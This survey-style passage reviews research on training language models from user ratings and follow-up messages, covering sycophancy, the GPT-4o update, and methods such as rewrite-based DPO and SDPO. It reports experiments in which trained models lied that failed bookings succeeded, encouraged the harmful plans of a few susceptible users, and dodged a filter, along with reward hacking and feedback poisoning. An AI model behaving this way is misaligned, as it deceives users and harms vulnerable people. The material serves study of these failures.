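The company then committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception or personality, even when A/B tests look good, and to adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes. The released model had shifted toward winning users' approval at the expense of their interests, but the episode doesn't show how much of that shift came from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

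### Simulated users and a vulnerable two percent

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested a case in which user approval was the only reward, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model from Meta. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. After each round, the team retrained the model on these ratings with KTO, described in the previous section, and collected new conversations with the updated version.

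Within a few rounds the model learned harmful behavior that its safety training had discouraged. In therapy-style chats, where simulated users rewarded encouragement, it encouraged violence and drug use. In another setting it had to book tickets with a tool that always failed. Users, who could not see the failure, gave bad ratings when the model admitted it, so the model learned to say the booking had gone through.

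At first, every simulated user in the therapy chats rewarded encouragement. This was unrealistic, so the team split the users into two groups. A few, whose background descriptions suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, still rewarded encouragement. The rest were independent and rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

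Such a small group is enough because the model can give different answers to different people. If a user's messages reveal what that user will reward, the model can encourage the 2% and raise the average reward without lowering the reward from the other 98%. Paid annotators are harder to exploit because the model usually receives no information about who will judge its answer.

Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards and also checked whether ordinary tests would catch the problem:

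| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Mixing in standard safety data, up to 75% of the training set | Little reduction in harm, but better scores on safety tests |
| Having another language model remove harmful conversations before training | Some reduction, but no version worked well in every setting |
| Running standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity | Often no change, and with 2% susceptible users no difference from the original model |

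In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of travelling instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter did not reliably flag this as harmful.

Williams and colleagues simulated their users and designed the ratings to be exploitable. Their experiments show that ordinary training can teach a model to find and exploit a small group of such users, but not how often this happens in practice. Evidence from real conversations is limited. *Who's in Charge?* found severe potential to distort a user's view of reality in fewer than one in a thousand Claude conversations, and could not establish whether training on ratings had contributed. Neither that study nor OpenAI's account shows a released model singling out vulnerable people because of their ratings.

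### Can other signals hold approval in check?

Developers reply that no sensible company trains on immediate approval alone. They can measure satisfaction over a longer period, add rewards that offset the incentive to please users, and test for bad behaviour before release. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) supports waiting to collect ratings until users have seen the outcome. In its experiment, a language model playing a shopper asked a chatbot to help it choose among three products whose features only the chatbot could see. The researchers scored the outcome at −1 if the shopper bought something that lacked a required feature, 0 if it bought nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase at a good price. When the shopper rated the chatbot straight after the conversation, training raised satisfaction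 but lowered the outcome score below zero. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two products had the 8K resolution the shopper wanted, although none of the three did. When the shopper saw a simulation of how the purchase turned out before rating the chatbot, training improved both satisfaction and outcomes. The chatbot trained on these later ratings also did better in a study with real people.

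Asking users for ratings later is not enough by itself, however. In another study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people discussed personal matters with an assigned chatbot every other day for three weeks. Those with the agreeable chatbot consistently found the conversations more helpful than those with a neutral one, and their sense that it understood them grew faster. At the end they were slightly less satisfied with their real-life social contacts, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. Ratings collected over the three weeks would therefore still have favoured the flattering version, because the drawback appeared only when the researchers asked about something other than the chatbot. In the shopping experiment, raters learned what had happened as a result of the advice, and asking users the same question later doesn't give them that information.

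Counterweight rewards have a firmer basis in theory than in practice. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false claim. They prove that the smallest penalty that prevents any increase in sycophancy is

$$\lambda=\max\left\{0,\ \beta\log\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^{r/\beta}\mid\text{agree}]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^{r/\beta}\mid\text{correct}]}\right\}.$$

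In the first header example this comes to 0.5, which cancels the extra reward for agreement and keeps the rate at 20%. Shapira and colleagues have not tested their version in a full training run, but they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a reward model chose among several answers. The penalty needs a detector for cases where the model agrees with a user who is wrong. Agreement can be implicit, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn the forms of flattery that the detector misses, much as the booking model learned behavior that its filter missed.

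Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, try to find such gaps in advance. They train one model to exploit the reward model and another, the auditor, to recognise the exploits. During the main training, the auditor lowers the reward for suspicious answers. They also found that a model trained to game coding rewards became more sycophantic, although it had not been rewarded for sycophancy. Developers may therefore need to check for flattery even after fixing reward hacks in unrelated tasks, such as the deliberately invalid tool calls in Cursor's Composer.

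A general preference model would do little to counteract thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that favours harmful answers. For *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic's researchers had a Claude model write 3,600 conversations meant to tempt a chatbot into confirming distorted beliefs or making personal decisions for the user, and kept the 360 most likely to succeed. They had a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness pick the best of up to 32 answers. Giving it more answers to choose from increased its influence but hardly changed the share of harmful answers. At OpenAI, the primary reward apparently did counteract such feedback until the company added other signals without checking whether the primary reward still had enough influence.

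Behaviour tests would probably have caught GPT-4o's flattery, since it was obvious to users within days. Behaviour targeted at certain users is harder to catch because a test must contain the cue that triggers it. Ordinary sycophancy also depends on such cues. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user just before the question, 14 models wrongly agreed with users about 7 percentage points more often. A company whose chatbot remembers its users will therefore underestimate sycophancy if it tests with questions that include no user profile.

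### Dishonest ratings

Sincere users sometimes approve of things a developer doesn't want. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), for example, reproduces a real log in which a user praises a model for breaking its safety rules. Other users may rate dishonestly to change the model for everyone. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues experimented on small open models and found that feedback from one ordinary user could make a shared model state falsehoods or write insecure code, while its score on a general knowledge test barely changed.

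Training that averages everyone's preferences gives each rater a reason to exaggerate. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove that under one existing method a single strategic rater can, in the worst case, make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad for the group. They also prove that if a method never rewards dishonesty, its worst-case benefit to a group of $k$ raters is at most $1/k$ of the best policy's. The proof of this limit relies on a classic theorem that a voting rule nobody can gain from manipulating must either obey one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options.

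Their compromise is to estimate what each rater values and then take the median. If four people's estimates for some quality are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 and a fifth person's is 10, the mean is 2.24 but the median is still 0.3. Under additional assumptions, raters have little to gain from lying, and the result approaches the best policy as the number of raters and the amount of data grow. But the method needs many varied ratings from each person, and most users leave few or none. Simply checking whether raters agree is just as hard, because usually only one person sees a given answer. A developer could show the same answer to several people, but that would turn some of the feedback back into annotation.

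Limits on accounts are easier to introduce. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) describes how Chatbot Arena protects its public ranking of models with rate limits, bot protection, detection of malicious users and, more recently, logins. The same measures would limit how much one person can contribute to a training set. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) tested two more measures, suspending accounts with suspiciously repetitive votes and discarding votes that contradict the usual results. Both helped, but people can make individual offenders harder to detect by using several accounts. Discarding unusual votes could also remove useful feedback from the training data, since an honest user who is the first to notice a fault will look unusual too.

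Some research aims to limit the damage from planted feedback rather than identify who planted it. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) works towards mathematical guarantees about how far planted data can move a model that keeps learning, and tests them on a simple reward model. *Bait* (2026) adds plainly harmful answers to those the feedback source scores. If the harmful answers score higher on average than the model's own, the method penalises learning from that batch. This suits automated sources better than live users, because no developer would want to show users harmful text. It would also miss a source that generally rewarded good answers but also rewarded one false claim.

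The last defence is to test each checkpoint before release. A broad test is not enough, as the general knowledge score in the experiments by Hillel and colleagues shows. A developer would also have to compare the old and new versions on the subjects and kinds of code that the latest ratings covered. OpenAI recognised GPT-4o's flattery after two days of public use, but that flattery was part of the model's general manner. A planted falsehood about an obscure subject could last much longer, because few users would ask about it and fewer would know the answer was wrong.

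## Finding feedback in what users write next

Users who never press a rating button still write follow-up messages, and in these they often judge the previous answer. The user who complained about the missing header had reason to be accurate, because a wrong complaint wouldn't have got her a working script. But a person or a model first has to identify which messages contain feedback.

### Five kinds of reply

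Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, count as feedback any part of a user's message that refers to the model's last answer. They sort it into five categories:

- Rephrasing: the user asks for the same thing again in other words, as if the conversation were starting over.
- Pointing out an error with a correction, as in "No, I wanted...".
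- Pointing out an error without a correction, as in "That's incorrect".
- Asking for clarification: the user doubts the answer or asks for something it should already have contained.
- Praise, including simple thanks.

A bare objection is an evaluative signal that the answer was unsatisfactory, and a correction is a directive signal because it also shows how the answer should change. When a user rephrases a request and the model does better on the second attempt, the two answers can form a pair for preference optimisation. A request for clarification is the mildest criticism, since it suggests the answer was on the right track.

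When users carry on without mentioning an error, their messages contain no feedback about it. Annotators who earlier examined 100 conversations with the 2019 self-feeding chatbot found 48 errors but only 11 pieces of feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found feedback more than twice as often in recent conversations, and they expect people to give more as models get better at responding to it.

Suppose the user with the customer list had replied to the repaired script in one of these five ways:

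| Next message | Best label | What could mislead a labeller |
|---|---|---|
| "It dropped the header" | Error, with a correction | She names the fault but leaves the fix to be inferred |
| "Are you sure it catches rows that differ only in capitals?" | Asking for clarification | The script may be right |
| "Actually, only remove duplicates from this year" | No feedback: she changed her mind | It is worded like a correction |
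| "Now sort it by surname" | No feedback: a new request | It would be a complaint if she had already asked for sorting |
| "Great, now none of my columns have names" | Error, with a correction | The sarcastic "Great" looks like praise |

Most of these labels depend on the earlier conversation. Sarcasm is a particular risk because praise is the category a labeller can usually recognise from single words. Even the plain complaint may or may not count as a correction, depending on the definition. The 2024 definition covers any information about the error, so "it dropped the header" qualifies. For their 2026 study, Don-Yehiya and colleagues required the user to supply the right information, and she has only partly done so.

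Real conversations contain similar cases. In one, a user asked how the model worked, received a general description, and then asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" The labelling model labelled this as a request for clarification, while the human annotator labelled it as a new question.

### How common feedback is

Much of the evidence comes from WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. Its creators offered free access without an account to people who agreed to have their conversations published. *WildChat* (2024) reports 2.7 million turns between April 2023 and the end of April 2024. According to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), it is probably the best public dataset of its kind but isn't representative, because heavy users are overrepresented and anonymous access may have attracted people who wanted to test the model's limits. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) points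 out huge unexplained spikes in daily conversations in a later, larger release, which identifies users only by scrambled internet addresses.

Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o sort WildChat's user messages. It labelled 26.5% of them as renewed attempts with feedback, 4.8% as renewed attempts without feedback, and 1.25% as praise. Another 40.4% were new requests, and the remaining 27.1% opened a conversation. Opening messages can't be feedback, and about 36% of the later messages contained a complaint or a refinement. Praise is rare partly because satisfied users often leave without replying. Users also have less reason to praise an answer than to correct it, since a correction may get them a better one.

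After the fifth turn, renewed attempts with feedback made up 83% of messages. This doesn't mean long conversations are mostly failures, because the labelling prompt showed GPT-4o the user's opening request and the current message, but not the answer in between. A user who was happy with each step and kept refining the same text would count as giving feedback every time. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, a user asked what wearing a hood meant in a fictional world and then asked how different social classes saw it. GPT-4o labelled the second question a renewed attempt with feedback, though it could equally have been a curious user's next question.

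Other counts on the same collection differ widely. In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o nine signs of satisfaction, such as gratitude, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as a request for revision. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi labelled every follow-up message in 34 WildChat conversations by hand.

| Who counted | Method | Feedback found in WildChat |
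|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | GPT-4o, with 18 specific signs | 12.8% of conversations with a follow-up |
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | Mixtral, an open model, with the five categories | 48.5% of 1,000 such conversations |
| Jin and colleagues | GPT-4o, comparing two user messages | About 36% of follow-up messages |
| Liu and colleagues | People, with the five categories | 30 of 34 second messages |

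The collection is the same, so the gaps come mainly from the definitions and the labellers. Only the figures for praise are close. Shi and colleagues found satisfaction in 1.3% of user messages, and Jin and colleagues counted 1.25% as praise. Developers can therefore expect many complaints and refinements and very little approval, but any exact figure for complaints depends as much on the labelling prompt as on the users.

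### How well a model recognises it

To label messages automatically, a program inserts a conversation into a prompt that defines the feedback categories. A language model copies each passage it identifies as feedback and assigns it a category. The program then discards any passage that doesn't appear in the user's messages.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested this on conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection gathered at Chatbot Arena. They had found 101 pieces of feedback by hand in 223 conversations, including 37 rephrasings and 9 instances of praise. Mixtral flagged 134 passages, of which 58 (43%) were feedback, and it missed more than 40% of the real cases. It gave the right category to only 38 of those 58, although it never confused praise with criticism. Without the category definitions, it returned 693 passages that matched none of the human labels. Asking it for a confidence score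 didn't help, because it gave the highest score to over 96% of its findings.

Liu and colleagues wrote a new prompt with worked examples for GPT-4o-mini to detect feedback. When the model had to label every message in a conversation, 61% of what it flagged was feedback, but it found only 36% of the actual feedback.

People don't fully agree on these labels themselves. Researchers measure agreement with Cohen's kappa,

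$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two raters agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If two people each call half of the messages feedback, chance gives 50% agreement, so 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70. Liu and colleagues reached that value when two of them decided whether messages contained feedback, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues reached 0.65. In Shi and colleagues' check, GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction, similar to the agreement between people.

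Newer labelling models would probably match human annotators more closely than these older ones do, but annotators can only guess what a user felt. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used 107 English conversations in which ChatGPT users had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. The task was to pick out the messages that followed those answers, which made up 17.8% of the total. Methods were scored on the share of flagged messages that were correct, averaged over stricter and looser cut-offs, so random guessing would score 17.8%. GPT-5.1 scored about 26% from the user's message alone. The best methods, including a much smaller model trained for the task, scored about 33%.

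Also showing GPT-5.1 the preceding answer lowered its score to about 20%. Saito and colleagues suggest that it misclassified ordinary changes of subject as dissatisfaction. Some messages are hard for anyone to judge. One user who wrote "5 more" after asking for "10 more" was dissatisfied, while a Japanese user who contradicted the model about a television programme had not marked its answer as dissatisfying. The useful clues also seemed to differ between languages, but the evidence is weak because there were only 20 Polish, 6 Spanish and 26 Japanese conversations.

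These results matter more for measuring satisfaction than for repairing answers. The Japanese user's correction was useful whether or not the mistake annoyed them. But a developer who treats every such correction as a sign of an unhappy user will often be wrong.

### Complaints that apply to everyone

A correctly labelled complaint can still be bad training data for a shared model. In one case from the 2026 study, a user asked for a pasta recipe and later said that it should be vegan. The labelling model classed this as a correction, but other users who ask for a pasta recipe may not want a vegan one.

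Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore used another model, Gemini-3-Flash, to classify whether addressing each complaint would improve the answer for other people asking the same question. Complaints about factual errors, faulty logic, safety or missing essential information meet this criterion, but complaints about taste or one user's circumstances do not. The model classified 47.9% of the complaints as meeting it. A human annotator reviewed 165 of the classifications and found 86.1% correct and 7.3% incorrect, but lacked the expertise to judge the rest.

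A shared model can learn from a reply like "It dropped the header", because almost anyone who removes duplicate rows wants to keep the column names. Requests like "Make it shorter" are less suitable because users differ in how much detail they want. Jin and colleagues used a language model to infer the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users from their messages, and classified 36% as preferring concise answers and 50% as preferring expansive ones. A shared model that learned from every request for brevity would therefore suit the smaller group.

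The test is applied to one complaint at a time, so it is too strict for tastes that most people share. In the same sample, 84.5% of users preferred a serious tone and 4.9% a casual one. A complaint about a joke in a business letter would fail as personal taste, although acting on it would please most users. Counting how many people make the same complaint would catch such cases. Complaints that fail the test can still be useful for personalisation, where the model adapts only to the user who made them.

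### Evidence that the content doesn't always help

Liu and colleagues asked whether the content of a complaint is more useful than just knowing that a user complained. They focused on criticism because praise seemed unreliable. In both WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones, and users often praised a model for answering requests it should have refused.

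They took 1,000 criticised answers from each collection and had GPT-4o-mini write two replacements for each, one based on the original request, the old answer and the complaint, and the other based on the request alone. A reward model then compared the two replacements.

When the reward model was given the user's complaint, the replacement written with that complaint won 48% of comparisons on LMSYS-Chat-1M and 44% on WildChat. When the reward model was given only the original request, the same replacement won 19% and 9%. Unlike the other replacement, this one revised an old answer, often from a much weaker model, so some of its losses may come from starting with a poor draft.

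In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues trained two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate 20,000 replacements of each type. They tested the trained models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions written by people, and on 500 questions from WildBench, which come from real users and are about five times as long. GPT-4 graded the answers. Higher scores are better on both benchmarks, but the scales differ.

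| Model and source of conversations | MT-Bench, from scratch | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, from scratch | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS-Chat-1M | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS-Chat-1M | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints improved MT-Bench scores in three of the four cases and made no difference in the fourth. It lowered WildBench scores in every case, and Vicuna ended up below the 26.0 it had scored before any of this training.

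Liu and colleagues offer a possible explanation. Requests in WildBench tend to be clear and complete, and a model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow such requests less closely. This could happen with the pasta example, where training pairs the improved answer, a vegan recipe, with a request that doesn't specify vegan food. Liu and colleagues did not remove personal complaints first. If about half of complaints are personal, as the later study found, many of their examples trained the model to treat one user's wishes as the right answer for everybody.

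### Evidence that judges miss the repair

Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied in September 2026 that complaints do help, but that the usual way of comparing answers hides the benefit. They ran the same experiment on planted faults, where they knew what was wrong, and on real complaints.

For the planted faults, they took 500 difficult questions, mostly on programming and mathematics, with answers from OpenAI's o3. Gemini-3-Flash then wrote four faulty versions of each answer, 2,000 in total. One version reversed cause and effect, one deleted a crucial detail, one swapped a name or number, and one reversed a logical condition. For the real data, they used 1,000 complaints that had passed the test of applying to everyone.

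The larger Gemini-3-Flash and the small open model Qwen3-8B each revised every faulty answer twice, once with the complaint and once without. Both revisions started from the same answer, which removes one weakness of the earlier comparison. A stronger model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, then judged the revisions. As a checker, it saw the complaint and decided whether a revision had addressed it. As a pairwise judge, it saw the conversation and both revisions, but not the complaint, and chose the better revision.

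| Result on real complaints | Gemini-3-Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Fault fixed without the complaint | 70% | 26% |
| Fault fixed with the complaint | 89% | 53% |
| Pairwise judge chose the version with the complaint | 32.5% | 35.0% |
| Pairwise judge chose the version without it | 55.4% | 51.8% |
| Pairwise judge chose the fix when only the version with the complaint had one | 34% of 215 cases | 54% of 274 cases |

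Results were similar for the planted faults. A comment that explained the fix raised Gemini-3-Flash's success rate from 86% to 96% and Qwen's by more than 30 percentage points. Comments that only named the problem raised success rates by 6 to 17 points, and comments that only called the answer wrong raised them by 3 to 10. When only the version with the complaint had fixed the fault, the judge chose it in 55% of cases for Gemini-3-Flash and 81% for Qwen.

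When an original answer and its damaged copy differed only in the faults, the judge chose the original at least 96% of the time. But two full revisions differ in many other ways. Without a complaint, the models made more changes to tone and layout, and the judge seems to have favored the more polished answers. Even when Gemini-3-Flash revised an answer once without the complaint and then again with it, the judge preferred an answer revised twice without it.

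Another likely cause is that the judge and the model being judged share blind spots. Gemini-3-Flash judged Qwen's revisions less accurately on questions where it, too, had needed the complaint (72%) than on questions where it had not (88%). Shared blind spots would also explain why the stronger Gemini-3.1-Pro judged Qwen's repairs more accurately than those of its close relative, Gemini-3-Flash. In a smaller trial with a third model, GPT-OSS-20B, the judge recognised 95% of the repairs, so the failure does not occur with every model.

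In a related result, Shi and colleagues had found that GPT-4 did not reliably favour answers written to suit a user's stated preferences until they gave it those preferences as a checklist. But a judge that is shown what the user wanted may reward an answer for addressing the complaint even if the answer got worse in other ways.

The same problem affects the fix rates for real complaints. The checker tests whether a revision made the change requested in the complaint, which favors a model that has read the complaint. This matters little for planted faults, because addressing the complaint also repairs a known error. Real complaints have no known error to check against, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues call their measure an approximation in that case.

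In the paper's own validation, the checker's verdicts agreed well with human annotation on planted faults (a kappa of 0.81) but poorly on real complaints (0.24). If about 60% of revisions passed, the average of the four fix rates in the table, a kappa of 0.24 would mean agreement on about 63% of cases, when chance alone would give 52%. The checker must therefore have mislabelled some of the 215 cases in which it found that only one version had fixed the fault, so the judge's 34% can't be taken as its true accuracy. But even if the version with the complaint was really better in just 60% of those cases, a perfect judge would have chosen it 60% of the time, so 34% would still suggest a bias.

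### What remains of each claim

Liu and colleagues' comparison of replacements is now weak evidence against feedback. Their lowest figures, 19% and 9%, come from a reward model that was not given the complaint, and the later study found judges unreliable under that condition. But the missing complaint can't fully explain the results, because replacements written using the complaint won slightly less than half the time even when the reward model was given it too.

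The training results are harder to dismiss. GPT-4 graded both benchmarks, and training with complaints raised most scores on one but lowered every score on the other. A general bias against feedback would have lowered scores on both. A better explanation is that the models may have learned personal complaints as general rules. A developer could test this by repeating the training with only the complaints that apply to everyone, which neither study did.

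Using planted faults, Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed that a complaint can contain information that a model fails to find by itself, and that a common kind of judge can miss the resulting repair. The rise from 70% to 89% on real complaints is stronger evidence that models do what users ask than that their answers improve. They changed only individual answers, not the model's weights, so their results don't show that the benefit would survive training. Both studies used old logs, and the researchers didn't ask the people who had complained whether the new answer was what they wanted.

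## Training on users' follow-up messages

To make a fix last beyond the conversation, developers have to use the user's complaint to update the model's weights. They can have the model rewrite its answer and then train it to prefer the rewrite, or they can use the complaint to identify which tokens in the original answer should become less likely. More recent systems first determine whether the user is correcting the answer or stating a personal preference, and train differently on each.

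### Training on a rewritten answer

Jin and colleagues start from the follow-up messages that GPT-4o labelled as renewed attempts with feedback. For each one, they give the model its earlier answer and the user's message and ask for a revision. They instruct it not to make the answer much longer unless the user wants that, to respect safety rules even if the user suggests otherwise, and not to mention the feedback. They use the revision as the preferred answer, $y^+$, and the original as the rejected one, $y^-$.

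The method also needs a short summary of each user's preferences. A language model reads the user's past messages and lists up to five points about how that person likes the assistant to respond. Training then uses the DPO formula from the first section with user $u$'s summary, $p_u$, added to the input, so every $\pi(y\mid x)$ becomes $\pi(y\mid x,p_u)$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ changes in the same way. The model can then learn to be brief with users whose summaries mention short answers, rather than with everyone.

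Jin and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations from WildChat. To avoid training Meta's Llama on ChatGPT's writing, they kept the users' messages and had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write new answers. As a result, the rejected answers were Llama's, although the users had complained about ChatGPT's. If a user complained that ChatGPT had exceeded a word limit, for example, the complaint would not apply to a Llama answer that stayed within it.

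Two filters remove bad pairs. The first uses a reward model, given the user summary, to score both answers, and drops the pair if the revision scores below the original. The second, a published method called RIP, screens for poor requests. It keeps a pair only if the rejected answer exceeds a minimum length and has a reward that is at least −1 and no more than 1 below the preferred answer's. The reasoning is that unclear requests tend to produce short answers, and that a large reward gap often means the request could be read in several ways. But RIP also discards pairs in which the rejected answer was rightly short or the revision was a big improvement.

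Without the filters, training on rewrites added 2.5 points on tests built from real users' conversations and 3.3 on standard benchmarks. With them, it added 23.4 and 17.7. Much of the benefit thus depends on a reward model, trained elsewhere, that selects which revisions to use. Variety among users also helped, as data from 1,268 people gave better results than the same amount from 10.

### How much the complaints added

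For their main test, Jin and colleagues set aside conversations from 100 WildChat users. OpenAI's o3 inferred each user's tastes from earlier conversations and compared Llama's answers with ChatGPT's original ones. Llama won 32.5% of these comparisons before training and 52.0% after training on the rewrites.

A control version, trained on answers the model regenerated without seeing the complaint or the old answer, won 46.3%. So about 14 of the 19.5 points came from a second attempt plus preference training, and the complaints added fewer than 6. Ten people each compared 50 answers and preferred the model trained on guided rewrites to the original Llama 72.6% of the time, but they did not compare it with the control.

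The complaints added even less on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions where a language model picks the better of two answers and the score is corrected for length. Llama scored 20.9% before training, 34.7% after training with rewrites from scratch, and 35.2% after training with rewrites guided by complaints.

Jin and colleagues also report a score of 77.9% on this benchmark for a method that handles requests with no follow-up. The model writes 64 answers to a request, a reward model scores them using the user summary, and DPO trains the model on the best and worst answers. The same procedure without the summaries scored 77.0%, so almost all of the gain came from the reward model. The summaries mattered more when o3 judged only how well an answer suited the particular user, raising the win rate from 52.7% to 61.0%.

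The gains in reasoning came from simulated users. Jin and colleagues took 10,000 wrong solutions to math problems from a collection in which people had marked every step as right or wrong. The simulated user pointed out the first wrong step without correcting it, using a comment such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". Training on the resulting rewrites raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%, and the improvement extended to science and general knowledge.

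This result is encouraging because pointing out a mistake takes less skill than fixing it. But human annotators had already found the mistakes here, and real users won't locate mistakes as reliably. The reported comparison is also only with the untrained model, so it doesn't separate the effect of the comment from the effect of trying again.

### Reading the old answer in hindsight

Kleine Buening and colleagues skip the rewrite. Their method, self-distillation policy optimisation or SDPO, runs the model over its old answer twice. The first time, the model sees only the conversation up to the request. The second time, the prompt also contains the user's next message, labelled as a future message that should guide the answer. For each token $y_i$ of the old answer, the method then computes an advantage:

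$$A_i=\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,o,y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})},$$

where $x$ is the conversation up to the request, $o$ is the user's next message, and $y_{<i}$ is the part of the answer before the token. A positive value means that the complaint made the token more likely, and a negative value means that it made the token less likely.

In one of their examples, a user writes "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?", the model replies "YES, water is wet.", and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only." The probabilities below are invented to show the calculation:

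| Token | Probability without the complaint | Probability with the complaint | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.60 | 0.66 | +0.10 |
| , | 0.50 | 0.05 | −2.30 |
| water | 0.70 | 0.56 | −0.22 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| wet | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

The comma receives most of the penalty because that is where the model continued instead of stopping. Once the model has written "YES, water", the words "is wet" are likely to follow whether or not the user complains. A single negative reward for the whole answer would have made every token less likely, including the correct "YES".

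Training uses these advantages in the policy gradient in place of a single reward. Averaged over tokens sampled from the model without the complaint, the advantage equals the negative KL divergence between the model's probabilities without the complaint and its probabilities with it. Raising the advantage therefore brings the model's behavior without the complaint closer to its behavior with it. This is a form of distillation, which normally trains one model to reproduce another's probabilities, but here the same model provides both sets of probabilities.

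A token with a very large advantage, positive or negative, can dominate the update. If the complaint had cut the comma's probability to 0.0001, for example, its advantage would be −8.5. Wang and colleagues, who use a related method in OpenClaw-RL, therefore cap each token's advantage. They also show the model a short written hint instead of the user's full message. Poor hints make training unstable, so they choose from several candidates the one that least changes the model's most likely tokens. In simulations, their system needed about 10.3 sessions to fit a user's preferences.

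SDPO has no step that decides whether a message is feedback, and Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that it hardly needs one. As evidence, they plot the advantages for 24 conversations. When a user asked for a more formal email, words such as "Hey" and "Just" received strongly negative advantages. When the user instead asked for 27 times 4, the advantages stayed close to zero throughout. Changes of subject sometimes produced slightly positive advantages, so the method can treat them as mild approval.

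Kleine Buening and colleagues also offer a theoretical justification for SDPO. They assume that users favour replies that bring them more reward, and that the model updates on a reply as an ideal Bayesian reasoner would. The advantage of a whole answer, averaged over the replies it might receive, is then $r(x,y)-\log Z(x,y)$, where $r$ is the user's hidden reward and $Z$ is a normalising term. They conclude that SDPO can be seen as implicitly optimising for what the user wants.

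$Z$ depends on the answer, so it can cancel differences in reward between answers. If an answer brings the same reward $c$ whatever the user says next, then $\log Z$ is also $c$, and the average advantage is zero however good or bad the answer is. Even under these assumptions, the average advantage measures how much an answer changes the user's next message, not how good the answer is, so the case for SDPO has to rest on experiments.

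### Results from 14,000 conversations

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small open models on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, the part of WildChat that Shi and colleagues selected for signs of feedback. The conversations yielded about 50,000 examples, each containing the context, an answer and the user's next message. The table gives scores before and after training. IFEval uses a program to check whether answers follow instructions such as a word limit, Arena-Hard uses a language model to judge answers, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning.

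| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Arena-Hard, maths and coding | Arena-Hard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B, before preference training | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
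| Olmo3-7B, after preference training | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

The only clear decline is Qwen3-4B's drop from 9.0 to 7.8 in maths and coding, and the same model made the largest gain, 8.2 points on AlpacaEval. Most of the other changes are small. IFEval has 541 prompts, so the largest improvement there is about seven prompts and the smallest is one.

When Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B simply to imitate the answers in the logs, its AlpacaEval score halved to 18.9, so the improvement did not come from copying ChatGPT. When they trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildChat conversations chosen at random, it still gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval and 0.6 on IFEval, about half as much as with the selected conversations, but lost 0.6 in maths and coding.

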